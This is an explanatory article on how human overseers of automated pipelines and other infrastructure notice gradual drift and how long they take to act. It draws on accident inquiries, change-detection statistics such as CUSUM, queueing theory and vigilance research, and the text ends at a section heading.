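# Human oversight of automated infrastructure: how operators notice that a system has drifted, and how long they take to act

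## What overseers of automated infrastructure do, and what counts as drift

Automatic controllers handle nearly all the moment-to-moment running of power grids, pipelines, railways, water works and telecom networks. They take in measurements and open valves, start pumps or switch lines. Human overseers remain responsible for the outcome, with the duty and authority to watch and review a controller's behaviour and, when necessary, to change or stop it. They include the operator on shift in a control room, the supervisor who takes the operator's phone call, and the engineer who goes through the records a month later. How well they oversee a system depends largely on how soon they notice that it no longer behaves as expected, and on how long they then take to act.

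Engineers call the automatic device the controller and the person on shift the operator. In American pipeline law, however, a controller is a qualified individual who monitors a pipeline remotely, and the operator is the company that runs it (Federal Register, 2009). Below, "controller" always means a machine, as it does in engineering.

### The layers of an automated pipeline

A pipeline might carry fuel from a refinery to a depot 200 kilometres away, with pumping stations along the route to keep the pressure up.

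The control loop is the lowest level of automation. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how it works. Operational technology means computers and networks that control physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction, which an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out. At one of our pumping stations, the loop might hold the outlet pressure at 60 bar, speeding up the pump if the reading falls to 59 and slowing it down if the reading rises to 61, without anyone taking part. According to NIST, a loop's cycle time can range from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, so that a loop governing flow along the whole line determines each station's pressure set point.

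The local controller is typically a small industrial computer at the station. A remote terminal unit beside it collects readings for the control room. PHMSA's *Fact Sheet*, from the US pipeline regulator, lists these readings as flow, pressure, temperature, density, tank levels and whether each pump is running. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) brings them to the control room and carries commands back. The operator there has displays of the line, and alarms that sound or flash when a value leaves its permitted range. A database called the historian stores the log of measurements, commands, alarms and events, which engineers later use to look for trends.

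Machine learning can be used at any of these layers. According to joint guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, predictive models are used mostly in field devices, local controllers, SCADA and historians, and language models mostly in the business offices above.

So the operator never sees the pipe. The number on the screen has passed through an instrument, a terminal unit, a communications link and a database. A fault in the pipe or in any of these components can change the number.

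### Approving, watching and reviewing

An overseer may have to approve an action before it happens. For example, a program analyzes vibration data and recommends replacing a pump bearing, and an engineer accepts or rejects the recommendation. CISA and ASD's ACSC call such systems passive and advise companies to route the recommendations through their existing procedure for changes to the plant. This form of oversight puts the least time pressure on the overseer, because nothing happens until someone agrees. But the engineer sees only what the program proposes, so a bearing it fails to flag never comes up for approval.

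Watching a controller that acts alone is harder because the operator usually sees only the results of its decisions. The time available to respond depends on the physics of the plant. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge distinguished failures by how quickly they develop. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, she argued, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. If the process can go several minutes without intervention, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly warn that when AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before the operator notices. They recommend building in points at which a person must step in, for instance when an output crosses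 a safety threshold.

Reviewing the records afterwards gives the widest view and the most time. An engineer with the historian can compare this month's pump speeds with last year's, which operators on shift rarely have reason to do. But a review finds problems only after they have occurred, and only if somebody carries it out. American law sets a minimum frequency for companies that run hazardous-liquid pipelines through SCADA. *Control room management*, in the eCFR, requires them to list, every calendar month, the safety-related points that staff have taken off regular scan, those with inhibited alarms, those that gave false alarms, and those that have carried a forced value for longer than the maintenance work required. (A forced value is one that somebody has entered in place of the live reading.) They must also verify their safety-related alarm settings whenever technicians calibrate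 or change the instruments, and at least once a year, with no more than 15 months between checks. A wrong setting introduced the day after a check could therefore remain for over a year before the next required check.

The same rule requires companies to define who may overrule the operator on shift and how one shift hands over to the next. The handover matters for slow changes because a change that takes six weeks spans 84 twelve-hour shifts, leaving very little for any one shift to notice.

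### Drift and its four sources

Drift is a lasting and usually gradual departure of a system's behaviour from what its designers intended, its testers measured or its overseers expect. This definition excludes sudden failures, which Bainbridge thought relatively easy to identify. Drift is defined relative to a baseline, the record or model of normal behaviour with which people or programs compare current behaviour.

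Suppose the pump at our station rises from 80 to 82 percent of full speed over six weeks, while the pressure on the screen stays at exactly 60 bar. At least four explanations fit these readings.

| Source of drift | What happened at the pump | True pressure | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads wrongly | The pressure sensor now reads 3 bar low, and the controller speeds up the pump until the reading is back at 60 | 63 bar | A second gauge on the same pipe |
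| The equipment has changed | The pump has worn, or fuel is leaking out downstream, and holding the pressure takes more speed | 60 bar | An inspection of the pump, or a comparison of the volumes entering and leaving the line |
| The controller or model has changed | Someone edited the factor that converts the sensor's signal into bar | 63 bar | The record of software changes |
| The expectation is wrong | The line now carries a slightly lighter fuel, which needs more speed for the same pressure | 60 bar | The density reading |

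The pressure display doesn't help in any of these cases, because the controller holds the pressure steady. More generally, Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, until the trend is beyond control. The fault shows up in how much the controller has to correct, here in the pump speed, so an operator who watches only the controlled value will miss it. The operator also needs to tell the possible causes apart because they call for opposite actions, and one who mistakes a leak for a faulty sensor will keep pumping fuel into the ground.

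A reading can mislead even when the instrument works. If someone forgets to remove a forced value, the screen keeps showing a plausible, steady number that nothing is measuring. One accident inquiry provides examples of both changed equipment and changed software. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, faulted the Olympic Pipe Line Company for failing to investigate and correct the cause of repeated unintended closures of an inlet valve at its Bayview facility. The board also criticised the company for doing database development work on the SCADA system while staff were using it to run the pipeline.

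Machine learning adds a case that doesn't fit neatly into one category. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe model drift as a loss of accuracy that occurs when a model receives data unlike its training data, and they note that changes to the production process can affect performance. The model itself is unchanged, but if it learned what pump speeds to expect from months of heavier fuel, the lighter fuel in the table makes its expectations wrong, just as it does the operator's. For the overseer, this case still belongs with the changed controllers, because the remedy is to retrain or replace the model, not to repair the pump.

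Operators' expectations can also adjust to a fault. This is probably the hardest case to catch, because the baseline moves along with the plant. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the pipeline regulator, describes two examples. In an accident at Kingman, the operator saw an alarm for the rate of pressure change and waited for the pressure to return to normal, as it had before. In another accident, near Gramercy, Louisiana, the operator remarked that he always saw certain leak alarms when he adjusted that segment of the line. The signals had usually meant nothing in the past, so both operators had reason to discount them, but in these accidents that expectation was wrong.

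### From fault to remedy

Between the start of a fault and its remedy lie several steps, and time can go missing at each. The change begins; a person or a program flags it; someone diagnoses it; the matter reaches a person with the authority to act; that person acts. Two intervals summarise the chain:

- detection delay = time of the first flag − time the change began
- response delay = time of the action that deals with the problem − time of the first flag

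Suppose the pressure sensor at our station starts to drift on 1 March. On 12 April, an engineer notices the rising pump speed in the log. A second gauge confirms the error on 14 April, a manager approves the repair on 17 April, and a technician recalibrates the sensor on 18 April. The detection delay is 42 days. The response delay is six days, including two for diagnosis and three for approval.

Delays in noticing a problem and delays in acting on it are worth separating because they have different causes. The best-known set of pipeline cases comes from NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005), which covered the 13 hazardous-liquid accidents that the board had investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. In ten of them, some aspect of the SCADA system made the accident more severe, and the principal issue was the delay between an operator's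 recognising a leak and starting to limit the damage. These cases cannot show how often operators respond promptly, because few, if any, leaks that are stopped within minutes become serious enough for a federal investigation.

According to the board's letter, operators at Winchester, Kentucky, shut down the line two hours after the leak alarm first alerted them. The board added that the evidence for a leak is often ambiguous, so operators call in others to help decide, and then spend time finding someone with authority even when they could have acted alone.

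Gramercy shows that measured response time depends on when the clock starts. An alarm indicated that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it. It came 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and the operator did not read it to the end and misinterpreted it. The same kind of alarm came on its own an hour later, and this time he understood it. Under the definitions above, the first of these two alarms was the flag, and the hour between them is response delay. An investigator who starts the clock when the operator understands the problem would count that hour as detection time. Figures for "time to respond" therefore can't be compared without knowing when each one starts.

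Regulators have also had to choose a moment to count from. The federal valve rule, as reproduced on the private site CustomsMobile, gives companies at most 30 minutes to close the valves around a rupture, counted from when they identify it as one. An earlier proposal had set a ten-minute limit for identification. PHMSA's *LPAC Valve Rule Final Vote Slides* (2020) list the removal of that limit among the changes, with companies to document their own method of identification instead. The fixed limit therefore covers closing the valves but not the diagnosis, the stage at which Gramercy lost its hour.

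### Why automation makes both delays worse

Bainbridge's paper is the classic statement of why we should expect trouble both when operators monitor automation and when they take over from it. She argued that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate the person away, but succeed only with the parts of the job they can specify. The operator is left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, plus two duties that the automation creates: monitoring that it works and taking over when it does not.

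Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can help, but then someone must notice when the alarm has failed. Operators can also be made to write down the readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and on more variables, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable.

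Taking over is no easier. Manual skill and knowledge of the process both fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced at controlling the plant. Such an operator can make the plant oscillate and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. Someone who has not been controlling the plant also lacks a current picture of its state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. In an emergency, operators don't have that time, and the task is harder than usual because something is already wrong.

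Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and some observation of plants, and she did not measure either kind of delay. She states parts of it more absolutely than the evidence allows. The half-hour limit applies to watching a source where almost nothing happens, and many operators have other work that keeps them in touch with the plant. She also granted that frequent alarms give an operator plenty of practice, so the argument applies most strongly to quiet, reliable installations. Improving a controller can therefore make its rare failures harder to handle, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

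She suggested modest remedies, either a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that is impossible, practice on a simulator. She acknowledged that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. By irony, she meant a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to reduce. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, go further and apply this idea to the discipline's own standard remedies, including training and procedures. When the NTSB surveyed pipeline control centres for its 2005 study, only 23 of 91 had a simulator. Most operators still learned on the job, where a leak might never occur during their training.

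## What theory predicts about noticing small changes

Bainbridge gave reasons to expect operators to notice faults late, but no way to estimate how late. Four standard calculations, on rare errors, small shifts, moving baselines and queues, give estimates for idealised people and programs. We apply each to the same imaginary controller, which adjusts pump speeds along our pipeline and makes 10,000 decisions a day, about one every nine seconds. A monitoring program checks each decision and flags the ones that look wrong.

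### Rare errors and the cost of checking flags

Signal detection theory applies to any detector, human or mechanical, that has to sort cases into signal and noise. Here the signal is a wrong decision. Flagging a wrong decision is a hit, failing to flag one is a miss, and flagging a right decision is a false alarm. How often each occurs depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is how well its evidence separates wrong decisions from right ones, and on its response criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before it raises a flag. A nervous operator and a relaxed one can be equally sensitive, but the nervous one has a lower criterion and so will have more hits and more false alarms. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) lists this separation of sensitivity from the criterion among the theory's advantages, and adds that the theory puts people,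 machines and combinations of the two on a common scale.

Now suppose that one of the day's 10,000 decisions is wrong, and that the program flags 99 percent of wrong decisions and 1 percent of right ones. On an average day it raises:

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 flags on wrong decisions
- 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 flags on right decisions

Only about 1 in 100 of those flags is true (0.99 of 100.98). An engineer who spends three minutes on each flag will work about five hours a day to find one error.

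When a program is right 99 percent of the time, most people overestimate how many of its alarms are real. They overlook the base rate, meaning how common wrong decisions are to begin with, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) showed the effect for a medical test and then for software that searches computer logs for intruders. He assumed two intrusions a day, which leave traces in 20 of a million log records. Even if the software caught every trace, it would have to limit false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The detection rate mattered far less, since lowering it from 100 to 70 percent reduced the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 percent.

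The same is true of the pump controller. Even if the program caught every wrong decision, only about 1 flag in 100 would be true. But if it flagged 0.01 percent of right decisions instead of 1 percent, about half its flags would be true and the review would take six minutes a day.

Engineers could cut false alarms to 0.01 percent with a more sensitive program, or they could keep the program they have and raise its criterion, which lowers the hit rate. Suppose that the evidence follows one bell curve for right decisions and another of equal width for wrong ones. A hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent then put the centres of the curves 4.65 standard deviations apart. (The standard deviation measures how widely values typically scatter around their average.) A criterion strict enough for 0.01 percent false alarms gives a hit rate of 82 percent, so the program misses about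 one wrong decision in six. Whether the stricter criterion is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the loss of five hours of an engineer's day.

The engineer who reviews the flags is a second detector. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed this arrangement, in which an automated monitor alerts a human one, and gave power-plant control rooms as an example. Suppose the engineer correctly judges 90% of true flags and 90% of false ones. (These figures are illustrative; laboratory experiments have measured people's actual accuracy.) Each day 0.89 true flags and 10 false ones reach the next stage, so 1 in 12 is now true. That's a large improvement, but it depends on the engineer and the program making their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same faulty pressure reading, the second check adds very little.

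Axelsson also believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. He admitted that nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, and he drew on research in power stations, mills and ships. He took this research to show that most operators would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its signals were false, and in our example 99 percent are false.

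The calculation assumes that every decision is either right or wrong, and Parasuraman and colleagues point out that the classic theory does divide the world into two non-overlapping states. Drift fits this badly. A sensor that reads 0.1 bar low in the first week and 3 bar low in the sixth was never right one day and wrong the next. (The fuzzy version of the theory in their title is meant to relax the division.)

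The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently and at a steady rate. A controller that has drifted will instead repeat the same kind of mistake, which can help the overseer notice the drift. Suppose its wrong decisions rise from one a day to eleven. The program now raises about 111 flags a day instead of 101. Nine in ten are still false, so an engineer who judges them one at a time will probably still distrust them. But the daily total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so it has risen by about one standard deviation, and the rise recurs every day.

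Acting on every signal from an intrusion detector wastes effort when intrusions are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead. Since the 1920s, statisticians have studied how long an overseer has to wait before a run of weak signals indicates a real change.

### Small shifts that persist

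The oldest method, which Walter Shewhart developed for factory quality control, is to set fixed limits three standard deviations above and below the average and investigate any reading outside them. For the daily count of flags, the limits would be about 71 and 131. After the shift, the count averages 111, so the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new average, and the count exceeds it about one day in 44.

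Fixed limits waste information, because a count of 125 today is just as acceptable whether yesterday's was 90 or 126. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations instead. His method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here x(t) is the latest reading, in standard deviations above its normal average, and h is the alarm limit. Subtracting the allowance k each time tends to bring the sum back to zero when there is only ordinary scatter. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls.

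A worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, uses 15 random readings whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the steps around the change are:

| Reading | x | S(t−1) + x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (last before the change) | 0.50 | 0.14 + 0.50 − 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.5 | 2.98 |
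| 10 | 1.86 | 2.98 + 1.86 − 0.5 | 4.34 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.34 + 1.14 − 0.5 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 | 5.91: alarm |

The alarm comes at the fifth reading after the change. None of the 15 readings falls outside the fixed limits. An operator who watched for unusual single values would have picked the highest, 2.14, which came before the change.

The example also shows why detection delay is hard to measure afterwards. An engineer dating the change from the log would naturally look for the last time the sum was zero. That was at reading 1, so the change would seem to have begun at reading 2, six readings before it actually did.

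One example proves little, so statisticians compare methods by average run length, the mean number of readings until an alarm. When nothing has changed, every alarm is false and a long run is good. After a change, a short one is. The chapter gives these values for the same CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5):

| Shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limits at 3 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all alarms false) | 370 | 465 |
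| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as fixed limits do, and it gives fewer false alarms. An engineer who counted flags once a day would find the change in the pump controller after ten days on average instead of six weeks, with a false alarm about every 15 months. Fixed limits are slightly faster for large, sudden shifts, and the chapter notes that engineers often run both together. After a repair, they can start the sum at half of h instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. This reduces the average delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average run between false alarms shortens only from 465 readings to 430.

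Could a cleverer method be much faster still? Gary Lorden, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, showed in 1971 that there is a limit. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out his result. Let γ (gamma) be the average number of readings between false alarms. When γ is large, the average delay, measured for the least favourable history before the change, is at least about

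log γ / I

where log is the natural logarithm and I is the average amount of evidence that each reading adds once the change has happened. For normally distributed readings whose average shifts by δ (delta) standard deviations, I = δ²/2. Roughly speaking, the detector has to collect log γ units of evidence before an alarm is safe, and it collects I units per reading.

With γ = 465, log γ is 6.14. A shift of one standard deviation gives I = 0.5 and a delay of about 12 readings. A shift of half a standard deviation gives I = 0.125 and a delay of about 49 readings, and a quarter gives about 197. Each time the shift halves, the delay quadruples, because the total deviation over n readings grows in proportion to n while the random scatter in that total grows with the square root of n, so the ratio of deviation to scatter grows only with the square root of n.

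The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, which is why it can give 12 readings when the textbook chart takes 10.4. The factor of four is also a limiting value. JMP's *Using ARL to determine the performance of a control chart*, a technical post from a statistics-software vendor, gives run lengths of 10.4, 38 and 139 for the three shifts on an unchanged chart, so each halving multiplies the delay by about 3.7. If engineers retune the chart for the smaller shift and keep the same false-alarm rate, the usual approximation for run lengths puts the factor for the first halving nearer 3, and this rises towards 4 as false alarms become rarer.

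Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms rarer adds less delay than detecting smaller shifts does. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, reports simulations of a related rule that also uses the probability of a change at each reading, here 1 percent. For a shift of one standard deviation, cutting the chance of a false alarm from 12 percent to 0.00056 percent lengthened the average delay from 7 readings to 28. Waiting four times as long can therefore either reduce false alarms by a factor of about 20,000 or allow detection of a shift half as large. A longer delay can thus overcome the base-rate problem, provided that the fault persists long enough for the evidence to build up.

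Lorden proved that the CUSUM reaches his bound when false alarms are very rare. Fifteen years later George Moustakides proved that no rule does better by Lorden's measure, at any false-alarm rate. These results cover every rule for when to raise an alarm, including any that a person applies in their head. An experienced operator who sees only these readings can't reliably beat the bound, but could by checking a second gauge, because another source of evidence increases I. If the second reading is independent and shifts by the same amount, I doubles and the delay halves.

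These predictions rest on assumptions that often don't hold in control rooms. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the method for normally distributed readings with a known standard deviation. The run lengths also assume that readings are independent. Pressures taken one second apart aren't, since a high pressure will probably still be high a second later, and a CUSUM fed with them will give false alarms much more often than the table suggests. Engineers also rarely know in advance what the readings will look like after a fault. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) describes a version of the CUSUM for that situation, which is expected to perform worse than one designed for the true distributions.

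The table also assumes that the average jumps to a new value and stays there, whereas drift is gradual. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), the software package that the textbook chapter used for its run lengths, can also calculate them for a gradually changing average. With gradual change, however, the baseline itself often matters most.

### A baseline that relearns

The calculations so far compare each reading with a fixed normal value. Few plants have one. Demand changes with the seasons and the line carries different fuels, so a baseline from last January would produce alarms all summer. A common solution is to let the program keep updating its baseline from recent readings:

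new baseline = old baseline + (today's reading − old baseline) / 30

Each day the baseline moves one thirtieth of the way towards the latest reading, which gives it a time constant of 30 days. Suppose the pump speed now drifts upwards by 0.02 standard deviations a day. At first the baseline falls behind. But the further behind it is, the bigger its daily correction, until the correction equals the drift:

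gap / 30 = 0.02, so gap = 0.6

The gap between the pump speed and its baseline is 0.38 standard deviations after 30 days, 0.57 after 90 days and 0.60 after a year. It levels off at 0.6 because the baseline ends up rising as fast as the pump speed. An alarm that requires a gap of 3 therefore never sounds, even though the pump speed rises by 365 × 0.02 = 7.3 standard deviations over the year.

Dividing the alarm limit by the time constant gives the fastest drift that can continue indefinitely without triggering the alarm. Here, the limit is 3 standard deviations and the time constant is 30 days, so that drift is 0.1 standard deviations a day. At just under that speed, the plant could move 36 standard deviations in a year.

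The choice of baseline matters more here than the choice of test. The following comparison, which leaves out random scatter, shows this for a drift of 0.02 a day.

| Baseline | Test | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Day 47 |
| Relearning, 30 days | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | About day 130 |
| Fixed | Limit at 3 | Day 150 |
| Relearning, 30 days | Limit at 3 | Never |

A CUSUM can still detect drift when the baseline keeps relearning, because a steady gap of 0.6 exceeds the allowance of 0.5 and the excess adds up. But if the drift is half as fast, the gap settles at 0.3, below the allowance, and the sum stays at zero. The fastest drift that the CUSUM misses would still move the pump speed by six standard deviations in a year.

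With scatter in the readings, a drifting system will occasionally trigger an alarm. If single daily readings vary with a standard deviation of 1, one will exceed the upper limit by chance about every four months while the gap is 0.6, compared with about every two years without drift. An engineer who investigates will find a reading somewhat above the recent average and a normal one the next day, which looks just like a false alarm.

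The update formula causes trouble only when its moving average becomes the standard of comparison. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* instead uses the same kind of moving average as the signal and compares it with a fixed normal value. With suitable settings, this method finds a shift of one standard deviation in 10.4 readings, the same as the CUSUM. One remedy for a moving baseline is to keep an old copy and compare the new one with it at intervals. In this example the baseline moves 6.7 standard deviations in a year, too much to mistake for scatter. Engineers then have to spend time deciding whether the movement is a fault or only a change of fuel.

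Axelsson describes a deliberate form of the same problem. Early intrusion detectors learned by themselves what normal use of a computer looked like, so an attacker could gradually train them to treat illegitimate activity as normal. A pump that wears gradually has the same effect, though nobody intends it.

The calculation assumes a constant rate of drift, a single variable and a baseline that learns from every reading, including the faulty ones. A program that stops learning whenever a reading looks suspicious does no better here, because a slow drift produces hardly any suspicious readings. The operators at Kingman and Gramercy also relied on past experience, judging their alarms by what those alarms had usually meant. Someone whose idea of normal comes from the last month or two would be in the same position as the relearning program, although the figure of 0.6 is not a measurement of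 human memory.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Once a program has raised a flag, the response delay begins, and part of it is often simply waiting for someone to look. Suppose one engineer reviews flags at an average of three minutes each, or 20 an hour. If flags arrive at random and review times vary at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the number of flags that arrive per hour and μ (mu) is the number the engineer can clear per hour, so λ/μ is the share of time the engineer is busy. With 18 arrivals an hour, the wait is 0.9/2 = 0.45 hours, or 27 minutes. With 19 arrivals, it is 0.95/1 = 0.95 hours, or 57 minutes.

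| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Flags that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | almost none |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 0.5% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 12% |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 35% |

One more flag an hour, an increase of under 6 percent, doubles the wait because it cuts the engineer's spare capacity from two cases an hour to one. The engineer needs that spare capacity to clear the backlog after a busy spell. An engineer who is busy 90 percent of the time can therefore take on almost no extra work without responding much more slowly, though a manager may think there is room for a little more.

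False alarms also slow the response. Suppose engineers cover four controllers like ours around the clock, working one at a time in shifts. Together they can clear 480 flags a day. Each controller raises 101 flags a day, so about 17 arrive per hour, and the average wait is 16 minutes. Then one controller drifts badly, and its wrong decisions rise from one a day to 100. Its flags rise to 198 a day, half of them true. The four controllers now produce 501 flags a day, so the queue grows by 21 a day for as long as the fault lasts. The drift therefore delays the response to itself and to anything that happens on the other three controllers.

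The formula's results depend heavily on its assumptions. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long, about 13 and 28 minutes. Real alarms tend to come in bursts when a single fault disturbs many instruments, which makes waits longer. The figures are also long-run averages. At 19 arrivals an hour, the queue takes days to reach its average length, so an engineer who starts an eight-hour shift with nothing waiting will usually see shorter delays than those in the table. The formula also assumes that reviewers never tire, take breaks, or skip flags when the queue is long.

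### What the calculations leave out

These calculations all assume that a person or program examines each reading. A program can do that, but an operator with hundreds of values on several screens can't. People look where they expect something to happen, so a pressure that has been steady for months will probably get few glances, and drift is most likely to go unnoticed there. The run lengths are numbers of readings, so the delay in days depends on how often someone looks. If an engineer reviews a trend once a week, the CUSUM's average of ten readings means an average delay of ten weeks.

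Selective attention can also help. An engineer who knows that a certain make of sensor tends to drift after two years will look at it more closely then. *Quickest Change Detection* gives a formula for how much this knowledge helps. If a change has a probability ρ (rho) of beginning at each reading, then −log(1 − ρ) is added to the evidence I that each reading provides. With ρ at 1 percent, this shortens the delay by only 2 percent for a shift of one standard deviation, but by about 24 percent for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. Background knowledge helps most when each reading provides little evidence, which is a reason to keep people who know the plant involved in reviewing it.

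The queue calculation ignores urgency, so a leak and a mislabelled tank both wait an average of 27 minutes. Reviewing urgent cases first doesn't shorten the average wait across all cases, but it does shorten the wait for the urgent ones. If one of the 18 hourly cases is urgent and the engineer always takes it next, it waits about 3 minutes, and the other 17 wait 28 minutes, only a minute longer than before. But somebody has to identify the urgent case before anyone has reviewed it, which is another detection problem with its own misses and false alarms.

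## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

The calculations above assume that someone examines every reading. The oldest evidence against this assumption comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whom the Royal Air Force asked to study why radar operators missed targets towards the end of a watch. In the test he published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a single hand move round a blank clock face in small equal steps, and had to report the occasional longer jump. Detections fell by 10 to 15 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

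### Watching for rare signals

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces detection curves from three laboratories that gave observers about 30 signals an hour. In one laboratory, detections fell from about 85 to 75 percent. In the other two, they started at around 70 percent and ended slightly above 50, after 80 minutes in one case and 120 in the other. These observers were therefore missing nearly a third of the signals before any decline set in. The decline can also start much sooner than Mackworth's half hour. In a comparison by Melrose and colleagues (2019), people's detections fell from about 80 to 70 percent over three periods of roughly four minutes each. (Jumping spiders doing the same task fell from 57 to 40 percent.)

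Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Ten years later, Jenkins found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

The two main kinds of explanation are that watching uses up a limited supply of attention, and that a monotonous display understimulates the observer, whose mind then wanders. The effect of the telephone call supports understimulation, because a call demands attention and so shouldn't restore a depleted supply. But a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that the ability to tell signals from non-signals declined more in demanding tasks, which depletion predicts and understimulation doesn't. The review concludes that each explanation is partly true and that several causes often operate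 together.

Craig proposed that observers start a session expecting more signals than they will get and report fewer as they learn the true rate, without any failure of attention. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this as a major contributor to the decline. If he is right, a rest break will do little for an operator who has correctly learned that faults are rare.

Researchers also disagree about what declines. Observers might become less sensitive, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting, or lapse (stop attending to the display for a while). In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. The disagreement has lasted partly because most observers raise very few false alarms. When the false-alarm rate is close to zero, a stricter criterion can only reduce hits, which lowers the sensitivity calculated by the standard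 formulas.

Thomson and colleagues (2016) tested for this artefact by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to four-legged and other animals, they still found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a different method and found evidence for a stricter criterion, a loss of sensitivity and lapses of attention. When other researchers applied that method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

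In a control room, the remedy depends on why an operator didn't report an odd reading. If the operator saw it but applied a stricter criterion and decided that it wasn't worth a phone call, clearer rules on what to report might help, but they won't help an operator who was thinking about something else.

Drift also persists, whereas an observer who misses a jump of the clock hand cannot see it later. A pressure sensor that reads 3 bar low at nine o'clock still reads 3 bar low at ten, when the operator has returned from a break. The vigilance decrement can therefore explain a delay of minutes or hours, but probably not one of six weeks.

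### How often should a person look?

A controller is nearly always right, which gives the operator supervising it another reason to look away. Automation complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants. Experiments on it typically count how many of the automation's failures people miss. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied, and Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied how well people detect a single failure in a session.

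Moray and Inagaki objected that a missed failure proves complacency only if the person looked less often than an optimal observer would have. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an operator looks at our pump controller every T minutes and has other work to do in between. Count costs in looks, so that looking costs 1/T per minute. A fault begins once every F minutes on average, and each minute that it goes unnoticed costs as much as c looks. On average it begins halfway between two looks and goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes, so faults cost cT/2F per minute. The total is lowest when

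T = √(2F/c)

With a fault every 10 hours (F = 600) and c = 12, the operator should look every 10 minutes. If an experiment allowed two minutes to report each fault, this ideal operator would catch one in five. If faults were 100 times rarer, the best interval would be 100 minutes, and the ideal operator would catch one in 50. Both scores look poor, even though the operator is not complacent in either case. Someone who looks every 10 minutes at a display that should be checked every minute is complacent, but would also catch one in five.

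An eye tracker can record how often people looked, which a count of missed failures can't show. Researchers still need a standard for how often people should have looked, which depends on penalties that a laboratory has to invent and on how reliable the automation is now. If the controller deteriorates until faults are 100 times more frequent, the best interval between checks drops from 100 minutes to 10, but an operator who still looks every 100 minutes is slow to notice the change. Whether people check enough therefore depends partly on how quickly they revise their estimate of the system's reliability.

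### Learning that an aid has become less reliable

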